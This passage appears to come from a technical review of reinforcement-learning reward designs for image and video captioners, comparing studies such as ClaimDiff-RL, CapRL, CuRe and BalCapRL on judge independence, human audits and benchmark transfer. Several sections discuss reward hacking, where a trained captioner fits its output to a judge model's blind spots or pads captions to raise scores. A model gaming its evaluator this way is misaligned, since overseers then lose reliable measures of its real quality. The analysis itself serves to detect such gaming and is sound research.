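As printed, this gives correctness 95% of the weight. But the paper explains that the weight is low because hallucinations are sparse, which suggests that correctness was meant to have 5%. The choice affects whether guessing is rewarded. Suppose that one of five questions and one of five sub-captions test the guess at three loaves, which has a 40% chance of being right, and that the verifier is perfect. Stating the guess raises expected completeness by 0.03 and lowers expected correctness by 0.12. The expected reward still rises by about 0.02 if correctness has 5% of the weight, but falls by about 0.11 if it has 95%.

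Tang and colleagues tested each half of the reward by removing it. In the table, the Prism columns give the share of questions answered correctly, and a higher hallucination score means fewer hallucinations. OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images.

| Training reward | ChartQA, Prism | ChartQA, hallucination score | OCRBench, Prism | OCRBench, hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
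| None (untrained) | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both, without selecting questions | 73.92 | 66.33 | 52.43 | 83.92 |
| Both (full method) | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

Adding the correctness term to the completeness term improved the hallucination score by 0.88 points on ChartQA and 1.16 on OCRBench. Both gains are small. Turning off question selection, which isn't aimed at hallucination, moved the OCRBench score by 0.83. The hallucination score is also much like the correctness reward, since both rely on a model's ratings of short pieces of the caption.

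Across all nine datasets in the hallucination test, the average score rose only from 70.19 before training to 70.57 after. The ablation used only ChartQA and OCRBench, the two datasets that improved most. On HallusionBench, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations, the score fell from 77.51 to 76.72. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that the second term lowers hallucination, and it doesn't support the paper's claim that the reduction is significant.

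The case for rewarding both correctness and completeness is stronger when captions are judged on usefulness. Training on correctness alone cut the OCRBench Prism score by almost ten points, presumably because the captioner stopped copying text that it might misread. Surprisingly, training on completeness alone also lowered that score, and only the combination raised it. Checking the caption's statements may help it answer questions, because a misread sign can mislead the reader. The full method raised the average over nine Prism benchmarks from 50.05 to 52.80, just above the 52.26 of the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

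### Searching for images with the caption

A caption can also be useful as a search query. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, reward a captioner according to the images that its caption retrieves. The system compares the caption with more than a million stored captions and takes the images that belong to the five closest. An image model turns each of these into a vector of length 1, $v_1$ to $v_5$, and does the same for the original image, $v_0$. The reward is

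$$R = \left\lVert \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} v_r \right\rVert + \sum_{r=1}^{5} \frac{\cos(v_0, v_r)}{2^{\,r-1}}$$

The first term is high when the retrieved images resemble one another, which the team takes as a sign of a detailed caption. "A bicycle" could retrieve almost any street or garden, while "a bicycle under a bakery sign" would narrow the results. A detailed caption of the wrong scene would also score well on this term, so the second term penalises such captions by comparing the retrieved images with the original, giving the closest match the most weight.

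The method needs no questions or human labels, but it is probably insensitive to small errors. Changing "two loaves" to "three loaves" in a caption would hardly alter which images are retrieved, and adding an invented bystander might just retrieve other street scenes.

Training produced a familiar trade-off, raising object recall for all six models but lowering object precision on both test sets for four of them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recall rose from 55.7% to 75.9% on a set of 500 COCO images, while precision fell from 82.4% to 80.3%. On the second set, recall rose from 55.0% to 67.0% and precision fell from 84.6% to 79.3%. The test checks objects against reference captions, so some objects counted as false may be in the image but missing from those captions. Precision for attributes, such as colours, rose for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both sets.

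In separate runs on the COCO images, rewarding only similarity to the original image improved the F1 score for objects by 11.0 points, while rewarding only consistency among the results improved it by 3.6. A later model, *Re3Cap-CIM-Qwen2-VL-7B*, keeps the retrieval reward and adds two components that check the caption for hallucinations and omissions.

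## Whether the evaluator is independent, and what human checks show

Most of the gains described so far were measured by automatic evaluators, some of which closely resemble the reward used in training. If a captioner learns to invent bystanders because one judge model accepts them, a second judge that also accepts them will score the new captions as an improvement. An evaluator is independent of the reward to the extent that the two make different errors.

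A judge's constant errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. The comparison becomes misleading when training changes how many errors the judge misses, which can happen even if the captioner hasn't learned to exploit the judge. Suppose a captioner makes 2.5 false claims per caption and the judge can detect 2.0 of them. If training halves the detectable errors and doesn't change the rest, measured errors fall by 50% and actual errors by 40%. If undetected errors also rise from 0.5 to 1.5, the captions contain as many false claims as before, but measured errors still fall by 50%.

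### Degrees of independence

Evaluators fall roughly into this order, from least to most independent:

| Evaluator | What it may still share with the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | Everything except the training images | The reward, calculated on new images |
| Same model, another prompt | The model's perception, knowledge and preferences | The diagnostic set in *ClaimDiff-RL* |
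| Another model, similar task | Mistakes common to current models, and the idea of what a good caption is | A recount of the same errors by GPT-5.2 |
| Another kind of test | Gaps in what both of them check | Multiple-choice questions, for a captioner trained on claim checks |
| People looking at the image | Details that people also miss | A blind check of every claim |

The same test can be more independent of one captioner's training than of another's. Prism's question answering is a new kind of test for a captioner trained on claim checks, but it has the same form as CapRL's reward. Reference captions can also link training to evaluation. If one model wrote the references for both, the evaluation will favour that model's choice of details, whichever model compares the captions with the references.

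Three of the claim-level systems divide the work as follows:

| Role | *ClaimDiff-RL* | CuRe | *BalCapRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting captioner | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Captions for fine-tuning | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| References for the reward | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
| Verdicts for the reward | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-4o-mini |
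| Main evaluators | Gemini 3 Pro with human captions; public benchmarks | A GPT model, Seed 2.0 Pro and other benchmark tools | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen2.5-72B |
| Human check of verdicts | About 300 labels | None | None |

*ClaimDiff-RL* used the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro for every role. Human-written captions are the main independent input to the diagnostic set, but they help more with omissions than with hallucinations, because Gemini makes the final judgment on whether a claim is false.

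CuRe's evaluators are more independent. A GPT model matches events on EventHallusion, a test for invented events in videos, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro answers the questions in the Prism test. The verifier used in the reward is less independent, because it and the captioner both come from the Qwen3-VL family and may misperceive the same things. Gao and colleagues report no human check of the verifier or of the captions.

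OpenAI models supplied the references and verdicts in *BalCapRL* and also grade captions for DCScore and CapArena-Auto. CaptionQA is the exception because it uses a Qwen model and an answer key.

### What the audit covered

Of these three studies, only *ClaimDiff-RL* includes a human audit of verdicts. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels against the image and the human caption, and agreed with 87% of them. The labels came from about 100 captions and covered both hallucinations and missing facts. Sampling error alone gives a margin of about four points either way, and the real margin is probably wider because labels from the same image tend to be right or wrong together.

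An accuracy of 87% is good enough for a rough count, but comparing captioners requires the accuracy for each one, which the study does not report. For example, two of the runs with different penalties had 1.60 and 1.32 hallucinations per image. If 80% of Gemini's labels were correct for the first and 95% for the second, the pooled accuracy would still be 87%, but the corrected figures would be 1.28 and 1.25, almost eliminating the difference.

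The audit provides little evidence about errors that Gemini missed. These could matter more than its false alarms, because a long caption contains far more accepted claims than rejected ones. Suppose captions average 40 claims each, of which Gemini rejects 1.5. At 87% accuracy, about 1.3 of those rejected claims are real errors. If 3% of the 38.5 accepted claims were also false, that would add almost 1.2 errors and nearly double the total.

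The experts saw each label before deciding whether it was right. Reviewers tend to accept a confident label when the image is unclear, so the 87% figure may be somewhat too high.

### Agreement with a second judge

The study also had GPT-5.2 count errors in the same captions. It covered the fine-tuned captioner and two captioners trained from it, with 160 captions each. These are the rank correlations between GPT-5.2's counts and Gemini's:

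| Captioner | Hallucinations, with reference | Missing facts, with reference | Hallucinations, no reference | Missing facts, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.651 | 0.372 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| Relative reward | 0.452 | 0.270 | 0.321 | 0.192 |
| Actor-only reward | 0.459 | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.166 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.284 |

The judges agree less about the two captioners trained by reinforcement learning than about the one that was only fine-tuned. With the reference, agreement on hallucinations drops by about two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Agreement on missing facts drops by only about one standard error.

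*ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to subtler errors. According to the paper, the fine-tuned captioner made obvious mistakes that both judges caught, and training removed those, leaving mistakes that are hard for any judge to catch.

Less variation between captions could produce the same drop without any change in the judges. Two judges agree well when some captions have six errors and others none, but if nearly every caption has one or two, small disagreements scramble the order. In a simple model, each judge's count is the true count plus random noise, and the correlation between the judges is

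$$r = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $V$ stands for variance. A correlation of 0.651 means that the noise variance is 54% of the true variance. If training reduced the true variance to 44% of its earlier value and left the noise alone, the correlation would fall to 0.45, almost exactly what the study found. The model is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows that a plausible change in spread could account for the whole drop.

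The concern is that training fitted the captions to Gemini. GRPO would then remove the errors that Gemini penalises and leave, or even encourage, those it does not penalise. GPT-5.2 would still detect some of the remaining errors, so the two counts would diverge, and part of the measured improvement would appear only when Gemini is the evaluator.

All three explanations may be partly right, and the published correlations can't separate them. Several kinds of data could:

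- The variance of each judge's counts, captioner by captioner, would show whether the spread really shrank. So would Gemini's agreement with itself under a reworded prompt, which should drop by a similar amount if spread is the cause.
- Human verdicts on the same claims, including those that Gemini accepted, would separate subtle errors from fitted ones. If the errors are subtler, both judges should miss more of them after training. If the captions are fitted to Gemini, its misses should increase much more than GPT-5.2's.
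- A second captioner, trained with GPT-5.2 as the judge, would allow a crossed comparison. Fitting predicts that each judge undercounts errors in the captioner trained on its own verdicts.

The study also omits a simpler figure, GPT-5.2's average count for each captioner. It concludes from the correlations that its main results don't depend on a single judge, but a constant gap between two judges doesn't affect a correlation. If GPT-5.2 found one more false claim than Gemini in every caption from a trained captioner, the correlation for that captioner would stay the same, but its gain over the fine-tuned captioner might disappear.

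### The same captions without a reference

Changing the evaluator's instructions can change the hallucination count as much as changing the captioner does. When Gemini rescored the relative-reward captioner's output without the human references, it found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and fewer missing facts. The number of captions with at least one hallucination fell from 111 to 77 out of 160.

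The captions were identical, so none of this reflects better captioning. The drop of 0.55 hallucinations is nearly as large as the 0.58 the captioner gained when the team moved from equal penalties to its default penalties. It would therefore be a serious mistake to compare a figure measured with references to one measured without them.

*ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the missing reference, which points the judge to details worth checking, but the prompt changed too. With a reference, Gemini looks for differences between two captions and is told to be strict about contradictions. Without one, it splits the caption into claims, writes its own checklist of important facts and ignores minor background details. Even an equally attentive judge would probably report fewer omissions under the second prompt. The higher hallucination count also may not be the more accurate one, since a mistake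 in the human caption could lead the judge to flag a correct claim.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini also agreed less without references. This is a reason to use references, although two judges given the same reference may agree partly because it leads them to the same details.

### Changing the judge during training

Ye and colleagues ran a different test in *BalCapRL*. They kept the evaluators fixed and changed the model whose verdicts supplied the reward:

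| Training judge | 3B: DCScore | 3B: CaptionQA | 3B: CapArena | 7B: DCScore | 7B: CaptionQA | 7B: CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 53.4 | 79.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.9 | 75.4 | −6.3 | 52.2 | 80.8 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | −5.2 | 54.2 | 81.1 | 41.7 |

Every judge produced gains on every measure, so the method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of GPT-4o-mini. Stronger judges mainly helped the 7B captioner, perhaps because it could make better use of accurate verdicts.

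All three judges come from OpenAI, though, and they used the same prompt. Swapping one for another wouldn't remove a preference that OpenAI's models share, and GPT-4o could reward that preference again in CapArena-Auto. The CaptionQA gains are the best evidence against a shared preference as the explanation, because they depend on correct answers rather than an OpenAI model's judgment, but they don't show whether the captions contain fewer false claims.

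### How well judges agree with people

Cheng and colleagues compared judges with the human votes in CapArena. They sorted the caption pairs into four levels by how far apart the two models were in the human ranking. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method matched the human vote, with ties counted as a possible outcome.

| Method | All pairs | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (hardest) |
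|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second person | 68.3 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 57.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 62.7 | 73.3 | 66.3 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Prefer the longer caption | 58.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 52.1 |

GPT-4o comes fairly close to a second person overall, but on the hardest pairs it beats the length rule by less than four points. Captions from the same model before and after training, or from two versions of a reward, are likely to resemble these hard pairs more than the easy ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current judges may well do better, but these votes don't cover them.

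The same judge ranks whole models much better than it ranks single captions. The 14 models form 91 pairs, and the reported correlations imply that GPT-4o with a reference ordered 84 of them as people did, while the length rule ordered 72 that way. Averaging over many captions cancels a judge's random errors, but not a consistent preference for one model's captions. Cheng and colleagues measured this bias as the gap between a model's win rate under the judge and under human voters. It averaged 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR, the word-overlap metric. A bias of 4.4 points is about as large as RubiCap's advantage over an ordinary judge in the earlier comparison, although it matters only if it differs between the two captioners.

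GPT-4o's own captions are also one of the three baselines in CapArena-Auto. If the judge prefers its own style, most challengers score slightly lower against that baseline. Training on GPT-5-mini's references might teach a captioner to write like OpenAI's models, and it could then regain some of those points without becoming more accurate.

Ye and colleagues used CapArena's human ranking to test a metric built from their own reward. Their b-CapScore is the harmonic mean of precision, recall and linguistic quality:

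$$\text{b-CapScore} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{R_p} + \dfrac{1}{R_r} + \dfrac{1}{R_l}}$$

Under this metric, excellent prose can't make up for very poor precision. The metric's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.956, against 0.943 for both DCScore and GPT-4o as a judge with references. With 14 models, that gap amounts to a few places in the ranking, so the three are practically tied.

The more important limit is that people rated captions from CapArena's models, which are general vision-language models that nobody had trained to score well on b-CapScore. They did not rate captions from the *BalCapRL* captioners, which were trained on nearly the same score. The correlation is good evidence that the metric works on ordinary captions, but training a captioner to raise the score can break that correlation (see the section on proxy rewards).

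### Errors that judges share

Replacing the judge is the usual way to look for reward hacking without human labels. It reveals less the more often the two judges make errors on the same claims, and less if they favour the same styles. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is mainly a matter of style, and a judge from another company may avoid it. Shared errors are harder to avoid because unrelated judges can accept the same false claim.

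*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they differed in both company and architecture, so a second very accurate judge may miss many of the first one's errors.

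Kim and colleagues then used single models to judge the others, treating the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. Some judges also greatly overrated models from their own provider, which Kim and colleagues connect with earlier findings on self-preference.

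Both effects could appear in *ClaimDiff-RL*. Its captioner learned from Gemini's captions and probably shares many of Gemini's mistakes, which Gemini would tend to accept. But the trained captioner counts objects slightly better than Gemini, so Gemini may reject some of the captioner's correct counts. The overall direction of the bias is therefore unclear without human labels.

Errors can also be strongly correlated between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. Averaging three judges whose errors correlate at 0.77 would reduce the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Forecasting probably overstates the problem for caption judges, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the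 same direction, whereas the contents of a photograph are already fixed.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If verifiers behave similarly on captions, a panel would be more useful for finding claims that people should check than for settling them by vote.

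None of these three studies tested captions. Their exact figures don't carry over, partly because a verdict on a claim is usually yes or no, so two judges that are both wrong about a claim automatically agree. The general lesson about swapping judges is still fairly clear. If a gain disappears under a second judge, either the original measurement is flawed or the two judges score captions by different criteria. If the gain survives, the first judge's quirks probably don't explain it, but errors shared by both judges still could. The swap is more informative when the second judge comes from a different company and uses a different prompt, and more informative still when people have checked the test's answers.

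### What a sufficient human test would involve

The human checks so far each leave out something important. Those in *ClaimDiff-RL* and VCap covered only errors that a judge had reported, and RubiCap's experts compared whole captions, which doesn't separate false claims from omissions. A test that could establish a gain in faithfulness would go roughly like this:

1. Choose images that played no part in training, and have the captioner describe each one before and after training with the same prompt. A captioner trained on a rival reward would make a useful third.
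2. Before anyone reads these captions, ask at least two people to list the important facts in each image. One person is not enough, because even CapArena's expert annotators sometimes overlooked details.
3. Split every caption into claims and have a person confirm that the splitting dropped nothing.
4. Mix the claims and show them one at a time with the image. The reviewers should not know which captioner made the claim or what any judge decided. Two people mark it as supported, contradicted or impossible to tell, and a third settles disagreements.
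5. Have people mark which of the listed facts each caption covers, again without knowing its source.
6. Report false claims per caption and per 100 claims, along with the share of important facts covered, and calculate the uncertainty across images.

Showing reviewers one claim at a time is important for blinding, because trained captions often have a recognisable length or style, and a reviewer who reads the whole caption may guess its source. Reviewers should still read some full captions at the end, since claims that are each true can be misleading together.

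Running the automatic judge on the same claims would then measure its accuracy on each captioner's claims, including how often it accepted false ones. That would also help explain the falling agreement between Gemini and GPT-5.2.

The work is considerable but feasible. If the number of errors per caption varies about as much as a random count, 250 images would give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.6 to 1.3 false claims per caption. With two captions per image, 40 claims per caption and two reviewers per claim, reviewers would need to give 40,000 verdicts. At 20 seconds each, these would take about 220 hours, plus time to list facts and resolve disagreements. For comparison, CapArena's 6,522 votes took about 257 hours, at an average of 142 seconds each.

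Developers could save time by checking every claim that a judge rejects and only a random sample of those it accepts, but this makes the estimate of false claims less precise. If 3% of accepted claims are false, a sample of 1,000 from one captioner would leave a standard error of about 0.2 false claims per caption, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.3 reliably.

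## Whether gains carry over to other measures and tasks

Without human judgments on that scale, the next best check is whether a gain also appears on measures that work differently from the reward. A gain that appears only on measures similar to the reward is suspect.

The more similar the measures are, the weaker this argument is. Longer captions tend to answer more questions and recover more of a reference's claims, so a captioner can gain on several measures just by writing more. Scores can also rise on several measures because the captions really did improve, but in something other than faithfulness. For example, a captioner that mentions twice as many facts but invents things at the same rate as before would do better on most measures.

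### Three captioners on three measures

In *BalCapRL*, Ye and colleagues compared three captioners that different teams trained from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. CapRL's rewards came from question answering, RubiCap's from image-specific rubrics, and BalCapRL's from precision, recall and language quality. Changes from the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B are in brackets.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
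|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 (+5.3) | 82.6 (+12.6) | −50.6 (−16.6) | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 (−0.3) | 71.1 (+1.1) | −29.5 (+4.5) | 149 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 (+7.5) | 75.0 (+5.0) | −3.8 (+30.2) | 175 |

CapRL gained most on CaptionQA, the measure closest to its own reward. Its DCScore gain suggests that its captions also improved in some way beyond question answering. However, DCScore also credits true details that the reference lacks, and captions three times as long can include many of these.

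The CapArena loss doesn't show that the captions became less true, because CapArena's judge compares whole captions and may mark down long, numbered lists. But length alone can't explain the loss, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions average 362 in length and score 79.8. False claims may have contributed. One test photograph shows a bird on a statue's head, and the human reference describes a stone hand reaching towards the bird. CapRL's caption describes a gloved hand that probably belongs to a gardener, and says the statue is holding an object that "could be a book".

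Separate scores for truth and coverage are more informative here. Xing and colleagues report both for CapRL on HAT, a captioning benchmark, using the factuality and coverage measures from CapMAS. Factuality, the share of claims that are true, rose only slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the caption lengths in the table, a CapRL caption would contain nearly three times as many false claims as before. That might be acceptable in a search index, but someone who relies on the whole caption would encounter more errors.

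For the video captioner in the same work, precision (the share of details scored as correct) fell on CaReBench, another captioning benchmark, from 81.5 to 70.5 for actions and from 80.3 to 70.6 for objects. Recall rose from 23.9 to 40.6 for actions and from 29.9 to 54.8 for objects. Xing and colleagues attribute the lower precision to denser captions, which add some hallucinations but also true details missing from the references. The published scores don't show how much of the drop comes from each.

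RubiCap's gain shrinks on other measures. In the team's own test, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained 3B captioner to the untrained one 68.6% of the time, but the 3B captioner's scores barely changed on DCScore and CaptionQA. Its gain of 4.5 on CapArena is smaller than the seven-point gap between two scores that Ye and colleagues report for what appears to be the same set-up. The 7B version did better, gaining 4.5 on DCScore, 1.1 on CaptionQA and 9.0 on CapArena.

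BalCapRL is the only one of the three with clear gains on every measure, and it repeated them with two other starting models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 7.4, 4.2 and 14.8 points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 13.6, 9.0 and 29.0. This is fairly good evidence that the captions improved in more than one respect.

However, Ye and colleagues chose measures that resemble their own rewards. DCScore combines precision and recall, as two of the rewards do. The language reward favours fluent, coherent writing, which a judge of whole captions is likely to notice, and the pointability rule is meant to encourage the usefulness that CaptionQA measures. CapRL's reward, by contrast, resembles only one of these three measures. The table also compares finished systems that were trained on different images, so it can't show how the rewards would compare under equal conditions.

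The choice of reward weights also slightly favours BalCapRL. Ye and colleagues weighted precision at 0.1 and the other two rewards at 0.3 each, and they say they did this to get better results. Their published comparison of weights uses the same three benchmarks. With equal weights, the CapArena gain falls from 30 points to 22 or less.

### Training without the language reward

An ablation in *BalCapRL* shows that the choice of measures can determine which captioner looks better. Both trained versions below give equal weight to their active rewards.

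| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All three rewards | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Judged only by DCScore and CaptionQA, the last captioner would be the best, but it ranks below the untrained model on CapArena. Ye and colleagues note the resemblance to CapRL and conclude that captioners need a separate reward for language quality.

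However, giving the language reward no weight also switches off the length rule, which acts only through that reward. In the earlier comparison of length limits, the captioner that could write up to three times the reference's length kept the language reward and still scored −62.7 on CapArena. Length, or what the captioner filled it with, therefore looks like a more likely cause of the loss than the missing language reward.

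### CuRe on outside benchmarks

The video captioner that Gao and colleagues trained with CuRe, their claim-level reward, also improved on several benchmarks that played no part in its training. The most useful is VCapsBench, because it separates wrong answers from missing ones. Subtracting the right answers from all the answers given leaves the wrong ones. Per 100 questions, the published rates work out as follows:

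| Captioner | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, untrained | 61.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 |
| The same, fine-tuned on Gemini 3 Pro's captions | 64.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| The same, after CuRe | 67.8 | 10.8 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

Fine-tuning made the captioner more like Gemini, with more right answers and more wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then reduced wrong answers by 2.2 and increased right ones by 3.3. Leaving things out can't produce that result, and padding wouldn't help unless it happened to answer the questions. This is some of the better evidence that a claim-level reward can make captions more faithful without making them less informative.

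CuRe's captions give slightly more wrong answers than the untrained captioner's, 10.8 against 10.2. The benchmark's inconsistency rate still falls, from 14.3% to 13.8%, because it divides wrong answers by all answers given, and the new captions answer more questions. The whole procedure, including fine-tuning, mainly added information to the captions.

EventHallusion tests for invented events more directly. Some of its videos show rare events, some switch from one event to another, and some test whether a misleading prompt causes the captioner to make errors. The overall score rose from 58.9 for the untrained captioner to 69.5 for CuRe, with gains in all three groups. A caption can fail by omitting the event or inventing another, so the gain partly reflects better coverage.

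On Prism, CuRe averaged 53.7 over six video benchmarks, up from 48.1 and above the 48.8 of the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. Two fifths of the total gain came from one benchmark, VideoMME, where accuracy rose from 52.0 to 65.4. On TOMATO, which requires close attention to motion, accuracy rose only from 21.5 to 22.9.

Neither test includes the captioner after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, so how much each stage contributed is unknown. On VCapsBench, fine-tuning accounted for six of the seven points of added coverage. If Prism behaves similarly, much of its gain may come from Gemini's captions rather than from CuRe.

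### When the captioner answers the questions itself

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the untrained model averaged 69.0 on CAPability, the fine-tuned model 69.5, and the model then trained with reinforcement learning on the relative claim reward 71.5. About two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from counting and spatial relations. The final model still describes colour and style less well than the untrained one, mostly because of fine-tuning.

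The study also tested the models on visual question answering, where they answer from the image without writing a caption first. The next table compares the average over five such benchmarks with the CAPability average. It also includes HRBench-4K, a benchmark of high-resolution images, because scores varied most there.

| Training | Question answering, average of five | HRBench-4K | CAPability |
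|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.2 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| Whole-caption judge with reference | 61.3 | 64.0 | 67.9 |
| Whole-caption judge without reference | 60.1 | 57.5 | 65.8 |
| Relative claim reward | 63.5 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| Actor-only claim reward | 60.7 | 62.0 | 69.3 |

Fine-tuning on captions lowered the model's question-answering performance by 8.7 points. The relative reward recovered 5.3 of those points, so the model still performed worse than before fine-tuning. About half of the recovery came from HRBench-4K.

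Reinforcement learning may undo some of the damage from fine-tuning almost regardless of what it rewards. The relative reward comes first on both averages, which would fit the captioner having learned to look more carefully, but the other results don't follow that pattern. The judge with a reference recovered more question-answering ability than the actor-only claim reward did, although its captions were worse on CAPability. Even the judge without a reference, which produced the worst captions, recovered almost two points.

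Another run avoided the problem by applying the actor-only reward to the untrained model. The model's average score rose from 66.9 to 67.5, with small gains on four benchmarks and a tie on HRBench-4K. The reward therefore did little harm to general ability and may have helped slightly.

*BalCapRL* includes a similar test on ten general vision benchmarks. The untrained 3B model averaged 72.6. Fine-tuning it on GPT-5-mini's captions lowered the average to 69.8, while BalCapRL, which also starts from the untrained model, reached 72.7. CapRL scored 72.3 and RubiCap 70.7. Ye and colleagues suspect that unbalanced rewards caused the declines with CapRL and RubiCap. These results are useful to developers who want one model for several jobs, but the benchmarks don't assess captions, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the captions are true.

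### Captions as training data

Since many captions serve as training data, developers can also judge a captioner by how well models trained on its captions perform. The reward does not measure this directly, so a captioner that had only learned to raise one evaluator's scores would be unlikely to produce better training data.

Xing and colleagues built models from a language model, a vision component and an untrained connector between them. Training had three stages: aligning the vision component with the language model, further training on about a million captioned images, and fine-tuning on instructions. Only the captions and images in the middle stage differed between runs. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the average score over 12 benchmarks was 55.5 without the middle stage, 56.7 with the ShareGPT4V dataset, 57.1 with DenseFusion and 59.7 with a million images captioned by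 CapRL.

The datasets contain different images, so the team also had CapRL write new captions for the images in the two older ones:

| Images | Original captions | CapRL captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V | 56.7 | 58.7 | 2.0 |
| DenseFusion | 57.1 | 59.9 | 2.8 |

CapRL's advantage evidently doesn't come from the choice of images, but the gains were uneven. Accuracy rose by about six points with both sets of images on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, but hardly changed on GQA, which covers everyday scenes. This matches CapRL's strength in copying out labels and numbers.

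Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on video. They trained a model with a 4-billion-parameter language component on each of three video datasets, once with the original captions and once with captions by CuRe. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Dataset | Captioned videos | Original captions | CuRe captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-Cap | 104,000 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 2.18 |
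| Tarsier2-Recap | 585,000 | 41.9 | 43.7 | 1.75 |
| LLaVA-Video-Caption | 178,000 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 2.04 |

The new captions improved 25 of the 27 reported scores, which include separate figures for short, medium and long videos. Half of the gain on LLaVA-Video-Caption came from one benchmark, MMVU, so the average for any one dataset is less reliable than it appears. The pattern across three datasets is less likely to be noise.

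These comparisons change more than caption quality, though Gao and colleagues write that they isolate its contribution. Switching the source of the captions brings in a newer model with further training, and its captions may be longer and laid out differently. Attributing the gains to reinforcement learning would require a run with captions from the same captioner before that stage, which neither study reports. For CapRL, this would mean captioning the same images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning. For CuRe, it would mean using the fine-tuned captioner, which the team already had as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

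The comparison also doesn't control for caption length. On CapArena's images, CapRL's captions are about three times as long as the untrained model's. The pretraining runs use equal numbers of images but don't equalize the amount of text, so longer captions give a model more words to learn from per image. A fair comparison would cut the captions to a common length or ask the untrained captioner for longer ones.

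Stronger models influenced the two studies' captioners in different ways. CuRe's captioner learned from Gemini 3 Pro's captions and references, so some of the benefit to the new models may come from Gemini's knowledge. CapRL's captioner was not trained on captions from a stronger model, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions and answers used in its training, which also influence what it learns to mention. There is less reason to worry that CapRL's captions suit only models from the same family, because a model built from InternLM and CLIP scored 59.6 with CapRL's dataset and 57.4 with DenseFusion, although the images differed in that comparison.

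A later experiment by Xing and colleagues in *CapRL++* shows how a single feature of the captions can produce most of a gain. They continued training Molmo2-4B, an open vision-language model, on the same videos with captions from four sources. The average over eight benchmarks was 39.6 with captions from GPT-4o, 40.1 with ShareGPT4Video, 40.6 with Tarsier2 and 45.9 with CapRL++. Four fifths of CapRL++'s advantage over GPT-4o came from three benchmarks with questions about when something happens in a video.

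CapRL++'s captions contain timestamps, which teach exactly this skill. On the other five benchmarks, the advantage was 2.0 points over GPT-4o's captions and 0.8 over Tarsier2's. According to the same paper, Qwen3-VL could already write well-formed timestamps before reinforcement learning, so the captions it wrote at that stage might have brought some of the gain too. None of the runs used them.

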